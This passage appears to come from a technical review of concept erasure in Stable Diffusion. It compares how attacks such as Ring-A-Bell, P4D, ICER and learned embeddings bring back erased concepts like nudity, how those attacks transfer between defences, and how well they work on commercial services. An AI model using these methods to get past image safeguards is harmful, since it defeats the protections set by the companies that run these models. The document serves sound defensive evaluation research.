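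UCE's low figure for tench may reflect damage to the model's ability to generate similar fish, which would leave an attacker less to recover. After the UCE edit, a classifier recognised goldfish in 60% of the images that should have shown them, compared with 76% after ESD and 98% in the original model.

The comparison also depends on the words the developer uses to describe the concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* introduces an erasure method that uses a set of varied descriptions of the concept, and in a further test on guns the researchers gave every method that same set. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against UCE fell from 36% to 20%, while its rate against ESD stayed at 20%. But UCE now did much more damage to related objects. In what appears to be the same camera test, recognition fell from 87% to 40% for UCE and from 68% to 60% for ESD.

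## Attacks carried over between ESD and UCE

An attacker who can't see a company's weights could erase the same concept the company did from a copy of SD 1.4, search for prompts that make the copy produce it anyway, and try them on the company's model. This works only if some of the same prompts get past both erasures. That might not happen between ESD and UCE, because they change the model in such different ways.

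Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, tested whether attacks transfer between models erased with ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. For each concept, they erased it from SD 1.4 with each method, searched for attacks on each of the four resulting models, and tried every attack on all four. The concepts included nudity, dogs, English springers, cars and jeeps.

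### Learned embeddings

For learned embeddings, Han and colleagues used Concept Inversion. The table shows the percentage of images in which a detector found the concept. The last column shows how much of the attack's effect survived the move from one model to the other:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{rate with the other model's embedding} - \text{rate without attack}}{\text{rate with the model's own embedding} - \text{rate without attack}}$$

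| Concept | Model attacked | No attack (%) | Embedding from the same model (%) | Embedding from the other model (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 10.4 | 70.1 | 60.4 | 84 |
| Nudity | UCE | 0 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 18 |
| English springer | ESD | 0 | 27 | 8 | 30 |
| English springer | UCE | 1 | 51 | 41 | 80 |
| Dog | ESD | 16 | 94 | 80 | 82 |
| Dog | UCE | 0 | 82 | 78 | 95 |
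| Car | ESD | 21 | 94 | 91 | 96 |
| Car | UCE | 16 | 99 | 55 | 47 |
| Jeep | ESD | 4 | 98 | 83 | 84 |
| Jeep | UCE | 4 | 99 | 81 | 81 |

Nudity embeddings transferred well from UCE to ESD but hardly at all from ESD to UCE. The embedding found on UCE worked 60.4% of the time on ESD, almost three times its 20.9% success rate on UCE itself.

English springers showed the opposite pattern. The embedding from ESD kept 80% of its effect when used on UCE, while the one from UCE kept only 30% when used on ESD. Embeddings for dogs and jeeps transferred well in both directions. Those for cars transferred almost perfectly from UCE to ESD and about half as well the other way. Neither direction of transfer was therefore consistently better.

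The way Han and colleagues counted objects may explain some of the difference between dogs and springers. They counted dogs and cars with a detector that accepts any breed or model, and springers and jeeps with an ImageNet-trained classifier that has to pick the exact class. An embedding that produces some other spaniel would count as a success for "dog" and a failure for "English springer". But the jeep attacks transferred well under the same strict test, so strictness can't be the whole explanation.

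The object percentages are consistent with samples of 100 images each, and the nudity percentages with samples of 134. With 100 images, the difference between 41% and 51% for springers on UCE could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 8% and 27% on ESD is too large for that. The paper gives one figure for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated searches.

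### Prompts made of ordinary tokens

Han and colleagues also moved token prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk between the models, with these results:

| Concept | Model attacked | No attack (%) | Prompts from the same model (%) | Prompts from the other model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 10.4 | 13.5 | 11.3 |
| Nudity | UCE | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| English springer | ESD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English springer | UCE | 1 | 1 | 0 |
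| Dog | ESD | 16 | 57 | 66 |
| Dog | UCE | 0 | 29 | 37 |
| Car | ESD | 21 | 46 | 64 |
| Car | UCE | 16 | 19 | 7 |
| Jeep | ESD | 4 | 32 | 7 |
| Jeep | UCE | 4 | 11 | 24 |

The nudity rows are weak evidence about transfer, because the prompts barely worked even on the models they came from. On UCE, 1.4% corresponds to two images and 0.7% to one. The token results for nudity fit a total of 141 images instead of 134, so the small rises on ESD don't come from a like-for-like comparison.

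Zhang and colleagues had far more success with the same attack, defeating ESD on 76.1% of their nudity prompts, compared with 13.5% for Han and colleagues. Han and colleagues counted only five kinds of exposed body part, which probably lowered all their figures. But strict counting probably isn't the only cause of the gap, because their rate without an attack is about half of Zhang and colleagues' 20.4%, while their rate with the attack is less than a fifth of Zhang and colleagues'. Han and colleagues' searches for adversarial prompts may also have worked less well.

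For dogs, prompts transferred from the other model succeeded more often than the model's own prompts on both ESD and UCE. The differences are only eight and nine images in 100, so they may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for cars on ESD, where prompts from UCE succeeded 64% of the time and ESD's own prompts 46%, or for jeeps on UCE, where prompts from ESD succeeded 24% of the time and UCE's own 11%. In those cases the search on the model itself evidently missed better prompts, so the success rate of a model's own prompts is not an upper limit for transferred ones.

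Some transferred prompts did worse than no attack. The car prompts from ESD lowered UCE's rate from 16% without an attack to 7%, presumably because the added tokens shifted the image towards something else.

### Clusters of embeddings

To explain why embeddings often fail to transfer, Han and colleagues plotted embeddings learned on the original SD 1.4 and on the four erased models. Embeddings learned on the same model tended to cluster together, separately from those learned on other models.

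Han and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that a search on the original model settles on an embedding close to the concept's name because small changes from there bring no improvement. Most erasure methods use the name to specify what to remove, so they mainly cover the region around it, and an embedding from that region is likely to stop working. An embedding that survives several kinds of erasure should lie farther from the name, where the methods have changed the model less.

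One detail of the plot supports them. Embeddings from the original model overlapped considerably with those from the Ablating Concepts model, and they restored the concept on that model but rarely did so on most of the other erased models.

However, the plot covers only a public figure's likeness, not nudity or an object. It also reduces 768-dimensional vectors to two dimensions, which can make clusters look more separate than they are. The distance between two clusters is the same in both directions, so separation alone can't explain why nudity embeddings transfer from UCE to ESD but not from ESD to UCE. The explanation would require another difference, such as one method covering a larger region than the other.

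There is also evidence that an ordinary search does not stay near the name. In the study of task vectors, the vectors learned for Van Gogh's style had, on average, no similarity to the vector for his name. The relevant region might instead lie in the text encoder's outputs, but Han and colleagues describe it in terms of the input vectors.

*M-ErasureBench* supports the prediction that embeddings learned on the original model transfer poorly. It covers ten everyday classes, including dogs and automobiles, erased from SD 1.4. On average, plain prompts containing the object's name recovered it in 26.5% of images from ESD and 18.5% from UCE. Embeddings learned on the original model recovered it in 41.2% and 35.7%, and embeddings learned on the erased models themselves recovered it in 91.1% and 90.4%.

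The most direct comparison with Han and colleagues' results is for dogs. In *M-ErasureBench*, embeddings from the original model recovered dogs in 31% of images from ESD and 23% from UCE. Han and colleagues got 80% and 78% by moving dog embeddings between the two erased models. The studies used different detectors and search methods, so the gap is imprecise. But we would expect such a gap if erasing a concept first forces the search to find inputs other than the concept's name, which another erasure is also likely to miss.

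Results in the benchmark also varied widely by object. Automobile embeddings from the original model recovered the object in 83% of images on ESD and 92% on UCE, so for automobiles, searching on the unedited model worked almost as well as searching on the erased one. Airplane embeddings recovered the object in only 7% of images on UCE, compared with 36% for the word "airplane" itself.

### An attack prepared on the original model

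Han and colleagues also prepared an attack using only the original SD 1.4, by searching for embeddings that would be hard to erase. The attack recovered nudity in 41.8% of images on UCE and 72.4% on ESD. For dogs, cars and jeeps, the rates were between 96% and 99% on both models. English springers remained difficult to recover, with rates of 47% on UCE and 13% on ESD.

The nudity result on UCE is twice the 20.9% that Concept Inversion achieved with full access to the UCE model, so the model could evidently produce much more nudity than Concept Inversion had found. The 3.7% for embeddings from ESD therefore reflects the weakness of one particular embedding, since an embedding prepared without using either erased model can do more than ten times as well.

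An attacker might find these rates hard to match, though. The search produces a series of candidate embeddings, and Han and colleagues state that one of them transfers but don't explain how to identify it. If they chose the one that performed best on the erased models, they used information that an attacker without access to those models wouldn't have. An attacker who could query the target repeatedly might try all the candidates, but only if the service accepted embeddings as input.

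### What could cause the asymmetry

The asymmetry in the nudity results does not establish that UCE generally leaves a subset of the gaps that ESD leaves. If it did, an attack that gets past UCE would usually get past ESD, but not the reverse. In the springer results, however, the attack transfers more easily from ESD to UCE. Several features of the experiment could also produce an asymmetry without any such relation between the methods.

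Without an attack, ESD generated nudity in 10.4% of images and UCE in none, so some successes on ESD would have occurred anyway. Subtracting these starting rates makes little difference to the result. The embedding from UCE still keeps 84% of its effect when used on ESD, and the one from ESD keeps 18% when used on UCE.

Some erased models may have been harder to attack, whatever the source of the embedding. For nudity, embeddings from Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts also had little success against UCE (1.5% and 5.2%), and even UCE's own embedding reached only 20.9%. The ESD embedding did work on the Ablating Concepts model, where it raised the rate from 2.2% to 42.5%.

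For springers, ESD was the hard target, and embeddings from Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts recovered them only 5% and 2% of the time. Pham and colleagues also found springers harder to recover from ESD than from UCE. In both clearly asymmetric cases, then, transfer failed to the model that better resisted a direct attack. Cars are an exception, because UCE's own embedding recovered them from UCE 99% of the time, but the embedding from ESD did so only 55% of the time.

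Han and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, and objects with ESD-x, which trains only those layers. They used UCE the same way for every concept, redirecting it to the empty prompt. When the results for nudity differ from those for an object such as springers, the cause could be the concept, the layers that ESD changed, or both.

The layers each method changes suggest an explanation for the nudity results, though this is inferred from how the methods work and Han and colleagues did not test it. UCE redirects the part of a text embedding that "nudity" uses and leaves many other directions almost unchanged. A search on UCE therefore tends to find embeddings that depend on those unchanged directions. ESD-u still has the original key and value matrices, so such an embedding produces nearly the same keys and values there as it did on UCE. A search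 on ESD-u can also use the directions that UCE redirects, so the embedding it finds may depend heavily on them and fail on a UCE model.

The object results don't fit this explanation neatly. ESD-x and UCE both edit cross-attention, so we might expect attacks to transfer between them about equally well in both directions. Attacks for dogs and jeeps roughly do, but those for cars show a weaker version of the nudity pattern, and those for springers show its reverse. Separating the effects would require erasing nudity and at least one object with both ESD-x and ESD-u, then repeating each search several times. All of Han and colleagues' results come from one base model, SD 1.4.

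### A second test of ESD and UCE

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, also transferred attacks from ESD to UCE, with SD 1.4 as the base model. For each concept, they used 900 combinations of prompt and starting noise that they had confirmed produced the concept in the original model. They compared Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk with their own attack, SubAttack, which also learns embeddings but requires each one to be a weighted sum of the vectors for real tokens.

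The table shows success rates on UCE:

| Concept | Attack | No attack (%) | Input found on UCE (%) | Input found on ESD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Concept Inversion | 23.0 | 77.2 | 18.3 |
| Nudity | SubAttack | 23.0 | 81.7 | 77.0 |
| Nudity | UnlearnDiffAtk | 23.0 | 78.2 | 41.3 |
| Church | Concept Inversion | 6.6 | 81.9 | 70.1 |
| Church | SubAttack | 6.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| Church | UnlearnDiffAtk | 6.6 | 61.7 | 13.3 |

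The first row shows one half of the asymmetry again. A nudity embedding that Concept Inversion found on ESD did slightly worse on UCE than the plain prompt. This UCE model was not hard to attack, since an embedding found on it directly succeeded 77.2% of the time. The resistance of Han and colleagues' UCE model therefore can't fully explain why embeddings from ESD fail on UCE, and something about those embeddings seems to matter too.

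For churches, the Concept Inversion embedding from ESD kept most of its effect when used on UCE, much as Han and colleagues found for dogs, jeeps and springers. Transfer from UCE to ESD remains unconfirmed because Chen and colleagues did not report how well the embeddings work in that direction.

With SubAttack, the asymmetry for nudity almost disappeared. Embeddings from ESD succeeded 77.0% of the time on UCE, and embeddings from UCE succeeded 81.3% of the time on ESD. For churches, as for springers, the attack transferred better from ESD to UCE. Embeddings from ESD succeeded on UCE as often as UCE's own, but embeddings from UCE succeeded only 42.4% of the time on ESD, compared with 91.3% for ESD's own.

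SubAttack had an advantage over Concept Inversion because Chen and colleagues gave it five embeddings instead of one and counted a success if any of them worked. If each of the five had an independent 18.3% chance, at least one would work 64% of the time, which would explain most of the difference on UCE. But embeddings for the same concept are unlikely to be that independent. In a separate test on ESD, Chen and colleagues repeated the SubAttack search 18 times. The first embedding alone succeeded in 61.7% of cases on average, and the first five together succeeded in 78.0%, compared with the 99% expected if their chances were independent. The extra attempts therefore help, but the published figures don't show how much of SubAttack's better transfer comes from them.

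In the same test, the success rate of the first embedding varied by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points. Differences of a few points between transfer rates, such as those for dogs and jeeps in Han and colleagues' experiment, therefore mean little. The difference between 60.4% and 3.7% is far larger than this variation.

### Related words and inherited associations

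Chen and colleagues explain successful transfer differently from Han and colleagues. SubAttack builds its embeddings from real tokens, so they could check which tokens had the largest weights. For churches, these were often religious names and places, such as "abbey", and included "kirk", a Scots word for church. Chen and colleagues conclude that erasure weakens the obvious words for a concept but leaves many related associations inherited from Stable Diffusion. ESD and UCE both start from that model, so an embedding that uses these associations has a good chance of working on both.

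If this is right, the embeddings should also work on the original SD 1.4, and they do. Nudity embeddings succeeded 97.4% of the time when they came from ESD and 95.9% when they came from UCE. For church embeddings, the rates were 87.2% and 85.6%. These figures make the case much stronger, because Pham and colleagues had shown this kind of transfer only in sample pictures of an artist's style.

The two explanations may be compatible, even though Han and colleagues look for transferable embeddings far from the concept's name and Chen and colleagues build theirs from the tokens most similar to it. If the erased name is "church", an embedding built from related words such as "abbey" could avoid that name and still produce a picture of a church. Neither paper measures how far from the name a successful embedding has to be, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it need not be very far.

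### Token prompts and other base models

Chen and colleagues' results for UnlearnDiffAtk contradict Han and colleagues' finding that token prompts hardly restore nudity on UCE. Prompts found on UCE succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 1.4% in Han's study, and prompts found on ESD succeeded on UCE 41.3% of the time, compared with 0.7%. Chen's team was well placed to get good results from UnlearnDiffAtk because two members had helped develop it and the team ran a new search for each combination of prompt and noise.

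The UCE models also differed. Without an attack, Chen and colleagues' model drew nudity in 23% of images and Han and colleagues' in none. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a more thorough edit in Han and colleagues' earlier study. Prompts found by attacking ESD raised the 23% by 18 percentage points, a third of the increase from prompts found by attacking UCE itself. For churches, the fraction was only about an eighth. Token prompts found on ESD can thus make UCE draw nudity, but much less reliably than those found on UCE.

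All these experiments moved attacks between copies of one model with one text encoder. This favours transfer, because the encoder turns the same tokens or vector into the same input for every copy. Zhang and colleagues tested UnlearnDiffAtk across different versions of Stable Diffusion and copies treated with Forget-Me-Not. They erased concepts from SD 2.1 only with Forget-Me-Not, partly because ESD's code was built on a different implementation of Stable Diffusion, so their test doesn't show whether attacks on ESD would carry over to newer versions.

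*Concept Acupuncturist* suggests that adversarial prompts may transfer poorly to another base model. On SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, UCE was comparatively weak at removing concepts from ordinary prompts. Yet against UnlearnDiffAtk prompts, it had the lowest attack success rate on one of four concepts and the second lowest on two others. The paper attributes this inconsistency to the prompts' limited transferability and recommends developing adversarial tests specifically for SDXL-Turbo. UCE may have scored well only because the attack was made for a different model.

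## Attacks prepared without the model they are used on

Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues transferred attacks between ESD and UCE, but they still ran every search on a diffusion model, either an erased copy or the original SD 1.4. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, introduced an attack that needs only the text encoder. SD 1.4's text encoder is CLIP, which anyone can download. The attacker can prepare a list of prompts offline before sending any to the target.

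### One encoder behind many defences

Ring-A-Bell estimates how a concept shows up in the encoder's output. It then looks for ordinary tokens that produce a similar output, whether or not they name the concept.

ESD and UCE leave the encoder unchanged, so the original model and both erased models turn a prompt $p$ into the same embeddings, $f(p)$. The models differ only in how they process those embeddings.

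For the prompt to bring the concept back, $f(p)$ must resemble a request for the concept closely enough that the original model would draw it, and the edit must have left the model's response to $f(p)$ largely unchanged. An attacker can learn a good deal about the first condition from the encoder, but nothing about the second. Because the defences share an encoder, one list of prompts can work on many of them, but whether it defeats a particular defence depends on how much that defence's edit changes the model's response to prompts that don't name the concept.

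### Ring-A-Bell on ESD and UCE

Hsu and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell on 95 I2P prompts that often produce nudity, generating one image per prompt. Their ESD model, ESD-u with $\eta = 1$, produced nudity for 12.6% of the original prompts and 35.8% of the Ring-A-Bell versions. When they made three versions of each prompt and counted a success if any of them produced nudity, the rate rose to 55.8%. They did not test UCE.

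The new prompts also produce nudity more often than the old ones in the unedited model, where the success rate rose from 52.6% to 93.7% with a single version. ESD therefore still blocked most of the nudity the unedited model would have drawn, though much less reliably than it did with ordinary prompts.

Stable Diffusion's image filter stopped many of the images that got past ESD. With three versions of each prompt, the attack succeeded 55.8% of the time against ESD alone, 49.5% against the filter alone and 22.1% against both together. A company that runs the model on its own servers can use both, since its customers can't delete the filter.

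The success rates depend heavily on the search program used. With their original program, Hsu and colleagues' attacks succeeded about as often against ESD (35.8%) as against negative prompts (34.7%). When they switched to another program with the same goal, success fell to 11.6% against ESD but rose to 56.8% against negative prompts.

In 2026, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran Ring-A-Bell on ESD-u, UCE and RECE, the later method that builds on UCE. These are the success rates for nudity from the three studies, in per cent, with one version of each prompt for Hsu and colleagues:

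| Study | Unedited model | ESD-u | UCE | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 93.7 | 35.8 | – | – |
| Han and colleagues | – | 31.9 | 0 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 83.1 | 69.7 | 33.1 | 13.4 |

Shi and colleagues don't name the concept in this test, but it was probably nudity. Their percentages fit a total of 142 prompts, the size of the nudity set that Zhang and colleagues used for UnlearnDiffAtk.

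Results on how well each method resists attack differ between studies. For ESD-u, the rate in the 2026 test is about twice that in the other two. For UCE, it is a third in one study and zero in the other. The two UCE models probably differed in how thoroughly they had erased nudity, as did the models used by Han and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Shi and colleagues give no rates without an attack, so some of their 33.1% may not be due to Ring-A-Bell.

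The embedding that Han and colleagues prepared on the original SD 1.4 often restored nudity in the UCE model, so the zero doesn't mean that the model was safe.

Both studies that tested the two methods found UCE more resistant than ESD-u. This may be because Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts whose embeddings contain whatever "nudity" contributes, and UCE redirects much of that contribution while ESD-u leaves the keys and values intact. Neither study tested this explanation.

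Han and colleagues also tested Ring-A-Bell on objects. The table compares its success rates, in per cent, with those of UnlearnDiffAtk, which used each erased model's weights to search for adversarial prompts.

| Concept | ESD, Ring-A-Bell | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | UCE, Ring-A-Bell | UCE, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 62 | 57 | 29 | 29 |
| Car | 51 | 46 | 21 | 19 |
| Jeep | 28 | 32 | 30 | 11 |
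| English springer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nudity | 31.9 | 13.5 | 0 | 1.4 |

Ring-A-Bell, which used neither erased model, did about as well as UnlearnDiffAtk, which had full access, and clearly better for jeeps on UCE and nudity on ESD. The comparison probably overstates Ring-A-Bell's relative strength, because UnlearnDiffAtk performed far worse here than in other groups' tests. UCE again resisted attack better than ESD for dogs and cars. The explanation for nudity, that ESD leaves cross-attention unedited, can't account for those results, because Han and colleagues erased objects with ESD-x, which edits cross-attention.

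### What access to the erased model adds

In the P4D study, Chin and colleagues compared searches with different kinds of access on the same ESD model and the same nudity prompts. All of them wrote new prompts instead of adding tokens to old ones:

| What the search used | Success on ESD (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP only, matching tokens to a picture | 12.5 |
| The original model only, learning a vector | 11.9 |
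| The erased model only | 26.6 |
| Both models (P4D) | 50.7 |

When Chin and colleagues inserted random tokens into the original prompts, the attack succeeded 14.1% of the time. Neither search that ran without the erased model beat that rate. Access to the erased model roughly doubled the success rate, and access to both models doubled it again. The first three searches are general tools that Chin and colleagues adapted for the comparison, so a purpose-built attack with the same access might do better. Ring-A-Bell is such an attack, but they did not include it in this test.

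Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented an attack called ICER in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*. They also retested the 95 nudity prompts that Ring-A-Bell's developers had released. Under their stricter rule, an attack succeeded only if the new image showed nudity and also resembled the harmless image that the defended model generated for the original prompt. The success rate was 11.6% on ESD and 21.1% on RECE. Shi and colleagues found the opposite order, with ESD-u far easier to defeat than RECE.

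The same test gives a rough check on the role of the shared text encoder. AdvUnlearn retrains the encoder, so Ring-A-Bell's prompts no longer produce the embeddings they were chosen to produce, and they succeeded only 2.1% of the time. But they never succeeded against Receler, which instead adds a trained eraser module to the image network. Changing the encoder may help against this attack, but a defence can evidently resist it in other ways.

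### Prompts found on one defence and tried on others

Chin and colleagues also tried P4D's nudity prompts on defences other than the one they had attacked. They compared ESD, two strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and negative prompts. UCE was not among them. The table gives the percentage of prompts that worked, for prompts written from scratch:

| Tried on | Found on ESD | Found on SLD (maximum) | Found on SLD (strong) | Found on negative prompts |
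|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 17.8 | 19.3 | 41.3 |
| SLD (maximum) | 94.9 | 100 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| SLD (strong) | 96.9 | 83.3 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Negative prompts | 62.2 | 31.1 | 17.5 | 100 |
| No defence (SD) | 81.1 | 55.6 | 47.4 | 90.5 |

Prompts found on ESD worked on the other defences in 62% to 97% of cases, while prompts found on the others worked on ESD in only 18% to 41%. For the variant of P4D that inserts tokens into an existing prompt, the ranges were 55% to 94% from ESD to the other defences and 25% to 37% from the others to ESD.

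The negative-prompt defence ran on SD 2.0, which has a different text encoder from the SD 1.4 models used for the other three defences. ESD's prompts succeeded least often against it, as we would expect if a shared encoder helps transfer. Still, 62% of them worked, so a prompt made of real tokens can work with a different encoder. The type of defence changed along with the encoder, so the table can't separate their effects.

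The success of these prompts did not depend much on the starting noise. Chin and colleagues reran each successful prompt with ten new random starting noises against the defence it had beaten. On average, prompts made from scratch worked with 7.4 of the ten noises on ESD and with more than nine on either version of SLD. A customer of an image service, who may not be able to choose the starting noise, could therefore retry a prompt that fails.

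Chin and colleagues pooled the 405 distinct prompts from all four searches, and 151 of them (37.3%) beat every defence. A pool with equal numbers of prompts from each search would have given a lower figure. The percentages in the table are consistent with 196 prompts found on ESD and between 57 and 90 on each of the other defences, so the ESD search supplied nearly half the pool. It also supplied roughly two thirds or more of the 151, because few prompts from the other searches worked on both ESD and negative prompts.

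### Do prompts that beat stronger defences transfer better?

The P4D prompts that transferred best were the ones found by attacking ESD. ESD was the most protective of the four defences before the attack, but it failed most often once P4D attacked it. The results might therefore suggest that a prompt that gets past a strong defence will also get past weaker ones, but only if strength is measured before the attack.

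Chin and colleagues also chose their starting prompts in a way that favoured transfer from ESD. For each defence, they kept only the prompts that it handled safely and the unedited model did not, which left 361 for ESD but only 112 for the strong version of SLD. If both sets came from the same test of SD 1.4, at least 249 of ESD's 361 prompts (69%) had already got past strong SLD with no attack. The 96.9% transfer rate should therefore be compared with about 69%, not zero. For the maximum version of SLD, the same calculation gives at least 43%.

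The searches also differed. For the transfer test, Chin and colleagues ran the searches on SLD and negative prompts with the steering switched off, so those searches in effect ran on an undefended model. Only the search on ESD had to work around a defence. The prompts it found may have transferred well for that reason, regardless of how strong ESD is.

The ICER study avoids the problem with the starting prompts by using 466 nudity prompts that all the defences handled safely before the attack. ICER queries the target and examines the images. A language model rewrites each blocked request as fluent prose, using earlier successful prompts as examples. ICER defeated ESD for 48.7% of the nudity prompts, RECE for 29.6% and AdvUnlearn for 17.6%. On ESD it also recovered churches 52.8% of the time and parachutes 50% of the time, not far below UnlearnDiffAtk, which needs the model's weights.

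Chin and colleagues then tried ICER's successful nudity prompts on the other defences, with these results in per cent:

| Tried on | Found on ESD | Found on SLD (maximum) | Found on Receler | Found on AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 45.8 | 39.7 | 34.1 |
| SLD (maximum) | 53.7 | 100 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| Receler | 32.3 | 30.6 | 100 | 25.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17.3 | 21.8 | 13.5 | 100 |
| All four | 8.0 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 14.4 |

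AdvUnlearn was the hardest defence to beat, and prompts found on it were the most likely to beat all four defences. Chin and colleagues conclude that overcoming stronger defences produces more robust attacks. The transfer rates to individual defences suggest the opposite, because prompts found on AdvUnlearn did worse on each of ESD, SLD and Receler than prompts found on either of the other two defences.

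The last row favours AdvUnlearn because a prompt must beat every defence to count as universal. Prompts found on AdvUnlearn have already beaten it and need to beat only the three easier defences, while 83% of prompts found on ESD fail against AdvUnlearn. The difference between AdvUnlearn and Receler could also easily be chance, since the percentages fit 19 universal prompts out of 132 from AdvUnlearn and 28 out of 252 from Receler.

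ESD and the maximum version of SLD appear in both studies. With P4D, 94.9% of prompts transferred from ESD to SLD and 17.8% from SLD to ESD. With ICER, the rates were 53.7% and 45.8%. Most of the asymmetry disappeared when both searches started from the same prompts and had to work against an active defence. ICER's prompts are also very different from P4D's and its rule for success is stricter, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that prompts found against ESD transfer unusually well.

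The universal prompts still make a better small test set for a new defence than other prompts would, because they have already beaten several defences. But passing this test would not show that the new defence can withstand a search for prompts that defeat it specifically.

### Commercial image services

The early tests on commercial services took a lot of manual work. In 2023, Hsu and colleagues tried Ring-A-Bell prompts on Midjourney, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Runway's Gen-2, which blocked nearly all of the unedited prompts. To get nudity, the researchers had to change an average of 34 to 45 tokens per prompt, compared with 1.3 on a hosted version of SDXL.

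In early 2024, Chin and colleagues tested P4D prompts on DALL-E 3, Midjourney and SDXL, using only prompts that had beaten all four of the defences they tested. The prompts produced nudity 8.8% of the time on DALL-E 3, 30.7% on Midjourney and 56.1% on SDXL. The rates for P4D prompts in general would probably have been lower, because the selected prompts had already transferred widely. Chin and colleagues describe all three models as closed-source, although SDXL's weights are public.

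The ICER study repeated the exercise with several attacks:

| Source of the prompts | DALL-E 3 (%) | Midjourney (%) | SDXL (%) | FLUX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 8.2 | 3.3 | 100 | 100 |
| P4D | 10.7 | 22.4 | 94.5 | 87.9 |
| ICER | 35.6 | 41.4 | 86.7 | 100 |

Ring-A-Bell's prompts always worked on SDXL and FLUX, which had no added defence, so they work as clear requests for nudity even on quite different models. They failed on the commercial services presumably because the services blocked the prompt or the image, or because the models could not draw nudity. Chin and colleagues attribute ICER's higher rates to its fluent prose, which a filter is less likely to catch than a string of odd tokens.

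ICER's success rates may be somewhat too high. The study lists 128 ICER prompts, but its percentages for DALL-E 3 and Midjourney match 37 and 43 successes out of 104. If the other 24 prompts failed, the rates would be 29% and 34%.

These studies don't report that OpenAI or Midjourney uses concept erasure, so the results measure each service's protection as a whole. The results are also specific to the products tested. DALL-E 3 dates from 2023, and a service can change its filters without announcing it. P4D's success rate on Midjourney was lower in the ICER study than in 2024, but the two tests used different selections of prompts, so the drop doesn't show that Midjourney had become safer.

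## Tests of whether the concept is still in the network

When a model fails to draw a church after erasure, it may have lost the ability, or it may only avoid churches when the prompt contains the word. The picture it draws instead doesn't show which is true. Stable Diffusion produces coherent pictures even from random letters, so we would expect a coherent picture of something else in either case.

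*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure. In "destruction-based removal", the model loses the ability to generate the concept. The prompt still steers towards the concept, but the model assigns such images so little probability that it generates something similar instead. In "guidance-based avoidance", the prompt steers the model elsewhere, but the model can still generate the concept if another input leads there. Pham and colleagues' view of erasure as an input filter is one form of avoidance. The paper's team includes Gandikota, who developed ESD and UCE, and Pham and Hegde, who circumvented both.

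ESD is derived as a way to remove the concept from the network, but its training changes only the response to one prompt, so the model probably learns to avoid the concept rather than lose it. UCE is designed only to redirect the words that name the concept.

### Several probes on the same models

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from SD 1.4, one at a time, then tried several ways of bringing them back. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. It covers UCE, the two versions of ESD, and gradient ascent, a cruder method that trains on pictures of the concept with the usual loss reversed, so the model gets worse at removing noise from them.

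| Test | Unedited model (%) | UCE (%) | ESD-x (%) | ESD-u (%) | Gradient ascent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Learned embedding | – | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | – | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 6.5 |
| Filling a hole in a picture | 77.7 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| Completing an image after 5 of 50 steps | 78.0 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
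| Completing an image after 10 of 50 steps | 78.0 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 3.2 |
| Adding noise during generation | – | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 2.7 |
| Other concepts, plain prompt | – | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 52.2 |

Lu and colleagues class UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u as avoidance, but gradient ascent as closer to destruction. The results with learned embeddings support this for UCE and ESD-x, but ESD-u falls in between because its recovery rate is less than half of theirs. They trained ESD for only 200 steps, a fifth as many as in the ESD paper, so a longer run might have given different results.

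Gradient ascent resisted almost every attempt to recover the erased concept, but it also did the most damage to the model. Recognition of other concepts was about 20 percentage points lower than with UCE or ESD, so some of the method's resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

### Supplying part of the picture

Prompts test only how the model responds to text. Testing with visual context might show that the model can still continue a picture of the concept, even if no prompt makes it start one.

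In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues cut a square out of the middle of a picture and had the erased model fill the hole. UCE and both versions of ESD scored about 69%, not far below the unedited model. But the hole covered only 19% of the picture and the classifier saw the whole picture, so it could often recognise the object from the part that was left. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%. Most of the 69% therefore probably comes from the supplied picture.

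Lu and colleagues also measured how closely the contents of the hole matched the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-x 26.8, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. By this measure, ESD-u put less of the concept into the hole than gradient ascent did, which doesn't fit the classification of ESD-u as avoidance.

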